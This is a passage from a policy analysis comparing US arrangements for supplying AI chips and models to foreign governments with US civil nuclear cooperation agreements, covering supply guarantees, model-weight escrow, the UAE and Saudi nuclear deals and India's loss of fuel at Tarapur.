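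The programme's benefits go mainly to the sellers. The International Trade Administration says that selection for the programme does not guarantee a package an export licence, financing or diplomatic support. The published rules do not require anyone to keep the service running after a sale. The anchor member is the government's point of contact, and the team needs no particular legal structure. A buyer that wants one company to answer for the whole package must negotiate that itself.

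Financing comes closer to a state guarantee, but it mostly protects the lender. The Export-Import Bank, the US government's export credit agency, can lend to foreign buyers of American products or guarantee loans from commercial banks, repaying the lender if the buyer defaults. A government whose AI service stopped would usually still have to repay the loan, because export credit agreements normally keep the debt separate from disputes with the supplier. Buyers do benefit indirectly, since a US agency with money at stake has a reason to want the project to work. But the programme promises only a referral, after which each agency applies its own lending standards. Companies may also ask for political risk insurance, but this generally protects investors against the host country's government, whereas a recipient of American AI would need insurance against decisions by the US government.

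It is also unclear how much the programme adds to what companies would sell anyway. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue regardless. Buyers might be wary of that advice, because a government that uses exports for statecraft may also withhold them for that purpose.

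The US government made a more specific promise to Qatar on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) states that the department has agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Qatar's national AI company, QAI, may receive up to 100,000 of them, and the rest are for data centres that US companies operate in Qatar. The deal includes rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and the department will monitor compliance.

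This promise gives Qatar a published quantity and an end date, both of which the public framework with the UAE lacks. But "up to" sets only a maximum, and the announcement leaves open whether the department must license every chip that Qatar orders below it. The promise covers only chips, so it does not secure access to any model. It expires about three weeks before Trump's term ends in January 2029, so no later president will have to honour it.

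### Forcing supply and undoing promises

A state that guaranteed access might need to force a company to provide it. The Defense Production Act, which the defence secretary threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence. The act's definition of national defence includes assistance to foreign nations' critical infrastructure, so a president could perhaps use it to keep AI running in an ally's power grid. But a foreign government cannot invoke the act, and in a shortage of computing power a president might well use it to put American orders ahead of foreign ones. The act is also better suited to making a company deliver an existing model than to making its researchers stay and build the next one.

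A later government can undo most promises of access fairly easily. The Trump administration announced the end of the Biden administration's chip diffusion rule four months after its publication, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it in November 2026. That reversal helped many buyers, but the next one might not help them.

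A treaty would be harder to reverse but far from permanent. If a treaty and a later act of Congress conflict, American courts apply the act. The United States would then be violating international law, but an American AI company would still have to obey the act. A president can also withdraw from a treaty, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice.

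Congress can weaken a commitment by doing nothing. It let the Export-Import Bank's charter lapse for five months in 2015, and vacancies on the board then kept the bank from approving large deals until 2019. A country that had planned its data centres around American loans would have had to wait or borrow elsewhere.

Promises of money are more durable. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised to savings banks. Congress was free to change the rules, but the government had to pay for the damage. A treaty could set a sum for each wrongful interruption of access. Having the supplier's state deposit that money in another country in advance would be safer still, because a foreign government may struggle to collect damages from the United States during a dispute.

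### Four arrangements under three tests

The table sets out what a recipient could expect under four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Supplier goes bankrupt | New government in the supplier's state | Diplomatic quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | Service probably ends; the recipient claims damages | Company must follow any new export rules | Company must obey an order, though it may sue |
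| State alone | State must find another company | New government may withdraw or delay | Recipient depends on the state it is quarrelling with |
| State guarantee over company contracts | State pays for a substitute | Contracts continue unless the new government blocks them | State may block supply; any money held abroad remains available |
| Several suppliers, with weights in escrow | Other suppliers continue | Suppliers elsewhere continue | Suppliers elsewhere continue; the recipient can use the stored model |

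A state guarantee of a company's contracts works best against the risk of bankruptcy. The company provides the service and makes detailed promises about models, volumes and prices, and the state pays for a substitute if the company fails. The state would also have a reason to monitor the company's finances, which a small country would struggle to do itself. The arrangement is weakest in a dispute between the guarantor and the buyer, because the guarantor may be the one cutting off the supply. An outside tribunal could order the guarantor to pay, but it could not restore access to the model.

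Using several suppliers reduces that risk only if they answer to different governments. As an invented example, suppose each supplier has a 2 per cent chance each year of closing permanently. Over 30 years, a single supplier would have a 45 per cent chance of failing. With three suppliers that fail independently, the chance of losing all of them would be about 9 per cent, even if the recipient never replaced one. But if all three were American and the US government also had a 2 per cent chance each year of permanently cutting the recipient off, the chance of losing all three would be about 51 per cent.

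The other protection is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and releases it under agreed conditions. Software customers have long used escrow to protect themselves against a developer's bankruptcy, and Microsoft's Swiss repository works on a similar principle. Within, say, 30 days of each release, the supplier of a frontier model could deposit an encrypted copy of the weights and the software needed to run them. A custodian in a neutral country would hold the copy, and several parties would each hold part of the key. If a tribunal found that the supplier had wrongly stopped the service, the keyholders would combine their parts to unlock the model.

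Instead of handing over the weights, the custodian could run the model in a supervised data centre and let the recipient send it requests, as customers do through an API. This would make theft less likely and keep the recipient from removing the safeguards or training the model further. It would also reduce the temptation to invent a dispute to obtain the weights.

Escrow can still fail. The supplier's state could block a release during the dispute that made it necessary, so it would have to license both the deposit and any later release in advance. The custodian would need enough chips to serve the recipient's hospitals and tax offices, and idle chips lose value quickly. A tribunal might take months to rule, so the treaty should let it order temporary access within days. An annual drill, in which the custodian unlocks the latest model and runs some real public services on it, would reveal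 missing software or expired licences before an emergency.

Suppliers might also refuse. Anthropic gave the Pentagon a model that the company could not shut down remotely, but a foreign custodian would be harder to trust, particularly with a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. A possible compromise is to deposit the previous generation of the model, which would be good enough for most public services.

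Even a perfect escrow preserves only the models already in it. Like the nuclear fuel reserves that some countries have set up for reactors, it would give the recipient time to find another supplier or settle the dispute, but the recipient would still need someone to supply the next generation of models. So a treaty should probably combine escrow with a state guarantee of company contracts, and let the recipient resume its own frontier development if nobody restores the supply within a fixed period.

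## How the deals compare with US nuclear cooperation agreements

The United States has been promising other countries access to civil nuclear technology since the 1950s. Before American companies can make significant civil nuclear exports, US law requires a Section 123 agreement with the buyer's government. According to Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, 26 of these agreements are in place, including one with the United Arab Emirates. They are binding and usually last 30 years, and most of their terms are public. But they specify the buyer's obligations far more precisely than what the United States will supply.

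### Nine conditions and no duty to sell

The agreements take their name from section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Most of the restrictions concern two processes. Enrichment concentrates uranium until it can fuel a reactor or, taken further, a bomb. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* lists nine conditions, which a buyer without nuclear weapons must normally accept:

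1. Safeguards (inspections and accounting) continue for as long as the buyer holds anything supplied, even if the agreement ends.
2. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards to all the buyer's peaceful nuclear work, including work that uses nothing American.
3. Nothing supplied goes into nuclear explosives or serves any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand its material and equipment back if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement.
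5. The buyer passes nothing on to anyone else without American consent.
6. The buyer keeps the material physically secure.
7. The buyer does not enrich or reprocess the material without American approval.
8. The buyer stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium only where the United States has agreed.
9. The same rules apply to anything the buyer builds with sensitive American technology.

All nine provisions that US law requires in a nuclear cooperation agreement protect the supplier. The law does not require an agreement to specify a quantity of fuel, a price or a remedy for late delivery.

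Congress reviews each agreement for 90 days of continuous session, 30 for consultation with two committees and 60 for the full Congress. The agreement can then take effect unless Congress has passed a resolution against it, which the president can veto. If the president exempts a buyer from one of the nine conditions, the agreement can take effect only if Congress passes a law approving it.

Even with a cooperation agreement in place, each export needs its own licence, usually from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) explains that the agreements authorise cooperation but "do not guarantee" it. For example, President Reagan sent China's first agreement to Congress in 1985, but Congress made exports depend on presidential certifications about China's conduct, and suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen Square crackdown.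 The United States could not implement the agreement until March 1998.

The Atomic Energy Act also sets out when the United States must stop nuclear exports. The grounds include a nuclear test, a serious breach of safeguards and helping another country get nuclear weapons, although the president can waive the requirement. Buyers can at least read these grounds in advance, whereas nobody could read the grounds for the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic before it was issued.

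The same law lets the United States give some consents long in advance. In 1988 Japan received 30 years of permission to send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing, so it did not have to ask again for each shipment.

### What the UAE gave up in 2009

The UAE's agreement is the closest precedent for exchanging restraint for access, and it involves the same two governments as the AI campus. Under Article 7, the UAE may not enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or possess facilities for either. In his letter to Congress, printed with the text in the White House's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), President Obama called this the first such obligation on an American partner. The UAE had already announced that it would renounce both processes and rely on long-term foreign supply, but Article 7 made that policy a legal duty. The agreement entered into force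 on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, and runs for 30 years.

In return, the United States "shall endeavor" to take "necessary and feasible" steps to ensure a reliable supply of fuel, including timely exports. This is firmer than the promises to explore in Britain's non-binding memoranda with AI companies, but it is only a duty to try. The agreement is stronger on quantity, because the two governments must agree how much fuel the UAE needs to run its reactors reliably and continuously, and must take into account that it has given up making its own.

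The UAE has much weaker remedies than the United States. If one side materially violates Articles 5 to 10, the other may stop cooperating, demand its goods back and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Those articles cover storage, transfers, enrichment, security, military use and safeguards. The American promise on fuel is in Article 4, so the UAE gains none of these rights if the United States breaks it. The UAE could ask for talks, but neither side has to accept arbitration.

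The UAE's promise not to enrich uranium can also outlast the American supply. Under Article 17, the ban continues after the agreement ends, for whatever reason, as long as American goods covered by the agreement's controls remain in the country. If the United States stopped exporting fuel, the UAE could still be barred from making its own. A state that had given up developing frontier AI should refuse a clause like this, because it would lose both the service and the right to replace it.

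Some of the other terms give the receiving side more protection. A government that takes its goods back must pay their fair market value. Before acting on a breach, it must consider whether the breach was deliberate, and it should try to give the other side a reasonable time to correct it. The United States must also keep information from inspections confidential, as far as its laws allow. The public terms for G42's monitoring system include no duty of confidentiality.

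Giving up enrichment was a manageable risk for the UAE because it could buy fuel from several countries and did not rely on the American promise alone. In 2012 the UAE's nuclear company signed fuel contracts worth about $3 billion with six suppliers from the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Russia. A South Korean consortium built the country's four reactors at Barakah.

### Saudi Arabia's different terms

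The UAE also asked for protection against a neighbour getting a better deal. A minute attached to its agreement, which the Congressional Research Service (2020) quotes, provides that the UAE's terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of other Middle Eastern countries. If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE may ask for details and for talks on amending its agreement, but it does not automatically get the same terms.

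The clause may soon matter because the United States and Saudi Arabia have signed a Section 123 agreement. The American energy secretary signed it on 20 July 2026, and his Saudi counterpart signed two days later. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes it as the legal foundation for a "multi-billion-dollar partnership" lasting decades. The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. It was not yet in force as of 3 December, but AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that it would take effect later that month.

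Under the agreement, Saudi Arabia does not have to renounce enrichment. The two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment there makes commercial sense. If both then agree, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5 per cent and, after another study, to as much as 20 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Saudi Arabia also avoids the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. It accepts extra inspections only at sites involved in cooperation with the United States.

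The text does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology, as Menton points out, so Saudi Arabia has not secured that either. President Trump has also made the deal conditional on the kingdom joining the Abraham Accords and so recognising Israel. The agreement his administration sent to Congress does not include that condition, but the administration still considered it necessary, according to ABC News' *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026). A government can therefore sign an agreement, get it through Congress and still face a new political demand before delivery.

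The UAE has four working reactors and Saudi Arabia has none, but the UAE arguably gave up too much too early. Saudi Arabia resisted the same terms for more than a decade and got a possible route to enrichment. Only two of the 26 agreements, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet what American officials have called the "gold standard". For states considering an AI treaty, the more worrying lesson is that the supplier might later offer better terms to a state that held out. The UAE's clause reduces this risk but would be stronger if the better terms applied automatically.

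### How India lost its fuel at Tarapur

India lost a 30-year American promise of nuclear fuel after 17 years. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply all the enriched uranium for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, and India agreed to use no other fuel there. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a different reactor.

Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work if they wanted American exports. After a transition period, this requirement also applied to existing agreements. It covered India because the NPT does not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state. India refused, arguing that the United States could not change the 1963 deal by changing its own law.

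In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unanimously rejected licences to export 38 tons of fuel to India's Tarapur plant. President Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted to block the export, but the Senate allowed it by two votes in September. The United States approved no more fuel after that, although its agreement with India had 13 years left. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, which it did until the agreement expired in 1993. The United States maintained that India still needed its consent to reprocess the used American fuel.

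India had given the United States a serious reason to reconsider supplying it with fuel. But a new law, applied by a regulator, was enough to cut off the supply even though the president wanted to continue it and no company had gone bankrupt or broken a contract. India kept its reactors running because it had time to negotiate and France could make suitable fuel.

### Supply assurances after Tarapur

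The United States and India signed a Section 123 agreement on 10 October 2008, and India made sure that it dealt with this history. It lasts 40 years, with automatic ten-year renewals. Under Article 5, the United States undertakes to help India gain access to fuel from companies in several countries. It also offers further protection against interruptions:

- It will join India in seeking a fuel supply agreement with the IAEA.
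- It will support an Indian reserve large enough to guard against interruptions over the lifetime of the reactors.
- If supply fails anyway, it will join India in convening friendly supplier countries, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore it.

These fuel assurances are much more useful than a promise to try, because they set out what happens when the main supplier stops. But their legal force is doubtful. When President Bush sent the agreement to Congress, he described them as political commitments that the agreement did not make legally binding. A 2006 US law also conflicted with the assurances by making it US policy to try to prevent other suppliers from stepping in if Washington stopped nuclear exports to a country under US law.

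Access to other sellers helped India most. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export rules, exempted India from its ban after heavy American lobbying. India has since bought uranium from Russia, France, Kazakhstan and Canada. No American company has sold it a reactor, the Arms Control Association notes, although the agreement's American supporters had expected such sales.

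India obtained these terms without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons. According to Kerr and Nikitin, it also got advance US consent to reprocess fuel if it built a dedicated plant under IAEA safeguards. The UAE promised far more restraint and received a shorter and vaguer assurance. Bargaining power probably explains more of this difference than restraint does, as in the AI deals.

Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a fuel bank that does not depend on one supplier's goodwill. The agency owns a stock of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Kazakhstan, with room for up to 90 tonnes, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. Donors gave some $150 million to set it up, including $10 million from the UAE. A state can apply if it cannot get fuel from the market, from another government or by any other means. It does not have to give up enrichment, but it must have IAEA safeguards on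 all its peaceful nuclear work and no unresolved compliance problem. It pays the market price, which lets the agency replace the stock.

The IAEA's governors set these rules in advance, and its director general applies them, so a state does not need its former supplier's permission. The IAEA has also already arranged with Russia and China for the uranium to cross their territory. But the bank is small, and no state is known to have used it. India would not qualify, because some of its reactors are outside safeguards.

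### The terms side by side

The table compares the UAE's nuclear agreement with the published terms of its AI campus and of OpenAI's national partnerships.

| Term | US–UAE nuclear agreement, 2009 | US–UAE AI campus | OpenAI's national partnerships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding agreement between governments | Joint statements, an export rule and private contracts | Non-binding in Britain and Chile; contracts elsewhere are mostly unpublished |
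| Duration | 30 years | No published term; G42's licence exemption ends in April 2027 unless renewed | Often none; five years for one Abu Dhabi agreement |
| Forbearance | No enrichment or reprocessing | No published limit on developing AI; reported limits on Chinese technology | None published |
| Inspection | IAEA safeguards on all nuclear activities; US inspections as a fallback | Audits, and monitoring by American partners | None of the state's own AI work |
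| Retransfer | Only with US consent | Licence exemption only if every end user is on the approved list | OpenAI controls who can reach its models |
| Suspension | Listed breaches; 90 days' notice to end the agreement | The US government can change its export rules without notice | OpenAI reserves the right, on broad grounds |
| Remedy if supply stops | Talks only | None published | None published |
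| Publication | Full text | Short statements and the export rule | Full text for Britain; mostly announcements elsewhere |

US nuclear cooperation agreements are much stronger than the AI deals on legal force, duration and publication, although the practice of publishing them in full is weakening. Saudi Arabia's agreement comes with two confidential side letters, which may cover how much it must buy from American companies. A private AI contract may offer better remedies than a nuclear agreement, since the one between Microsoft and G42 reportedly provides for arbitration.

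Forbearance is the largest difference. In its nuclear agreement, the UAE accepted a permanent limit on its nuclear industry in exchange for a US duty to try to ensure supply. In the AI campus deal, it obtained chips while remaining free to develop its own models. A state can therefore get access without much forbearance, or promise forbearance without a firm guarantee of supply, but neither deal contains strong promises from both sides.

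### Uranium compared with models

A reactor typically runs for one to two years between refuellings, and fuel is a modest part of the cost of nuclear power, so a cautious state can store several years' supply. A state can't stockpile access to a hosted model, because it is a continuing service. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models within hours. If a supplier cut off AI access as the US cut off fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, governments would have hours, rather than years, to negotiate.

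A stored copy of a model's weights is the nearest equivalent to a fuel reserve, with the advantage that running the model does not use it up. But a frontier model can be out of date within months, whereas enriched uranium is as useful after ten years in storage as it was on delivery. A 30-year AI agreement would therefore have to specify how close to the frontier the supplied model must be, instead of naming a model.

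Inspection is also harder for the AI deals. Nuclear inspectors weigh and seal material, and US law sets special procedures for transferring more than 500 grams of reprocessed plutonium. Officials can count AI chips, and a system like the one G42 is piloting can record every workload, but a record of how much a ministry used a model does not show what the ministry used it for.

The difficulty is greatest with distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Distillation resembles reprocessing because the recipient uses what it was given to make its own supply. A supplier would want to require its consent for distillation, as Section 123 does for reprocessing. But reprocessing needs a large, distinctive plant, while the queries used for distillation can look like ordinary work and come from thousands of accounts. Inspectors might have more success looking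 for the training run that follows.

The right of return hardly works for AI. Inspectors can check that a government has handed back its uranium, but a government could return or delete a model's weights and keep a hidden copy. Suppliers will therefore prefer to host their models themselves, which lets them end access without recovering anything but leaves the recipient most exposed to losing it.

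Nuclear agreements also have some clear tests of a serious breach, such as a nuclear explosion, which is hard to hide or dispute. The closest equivalent in the draft AI treaties is a limit on computing power, but better training methods would let a state build a more capable model without exceeding it, so the parties would have to keep redefining what the recipient had given up.

### Arguments for and against the nuclear model

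Cullen O'Keefe's essay *Chips for Peace*, which Lawfare published in 2024, makes one of the most direct cases for a nuclear-style bargain. The name echoes Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civil nuclear technology. Under O'Keefe's plan, member states would regulate their own frontier AI and share its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also stop non-members from undercutting them, if necessary by restricting chips. Suppliers could withhold chips as they could enriched uranium, and advanced chips come from even fewer places than reactor fuel.

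Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect and audit them. Al Otaiba more narrowly compared the security rules for G42's chips to the safeguards on the UAE's reactors. His comparison is reasonable for chips, which are physical goods in known buildings, but weaker for the models that run on them.

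In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking an AI treaty need be no harder than the nuclear verification that states have managed before. That preparation is substantial and includes ways to check what chips have done without exposing secrets, and a basic inspection system that states can expand quickly. His conclusion applies mainly to AI that needs thousands of specialised chips, so it is more reassuring about large training runs than about distillation or misuse of a model.

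Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, doubted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that the IAEA is the best model for regulating AI. An obvious objection to that model is that IAEA safeguards track a scarce material that every bomb needs, while software can be copied. Tracking chips would partly solve this problem as long as frontier training needs a great many of them, but it wouldn't help with a model that somebody has already trained and copied.

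For a state deciding whether to give up frontier AI, however, the history of supply matters at least as much as inspection. When the United States stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, India recovered because France could provide equivalent fuel and Washington agreed to let it. If the United States cut off access to frontier models today, the best substitutes would be Chinese open-weight models, and the American chips to run them might need a licence from the US government.
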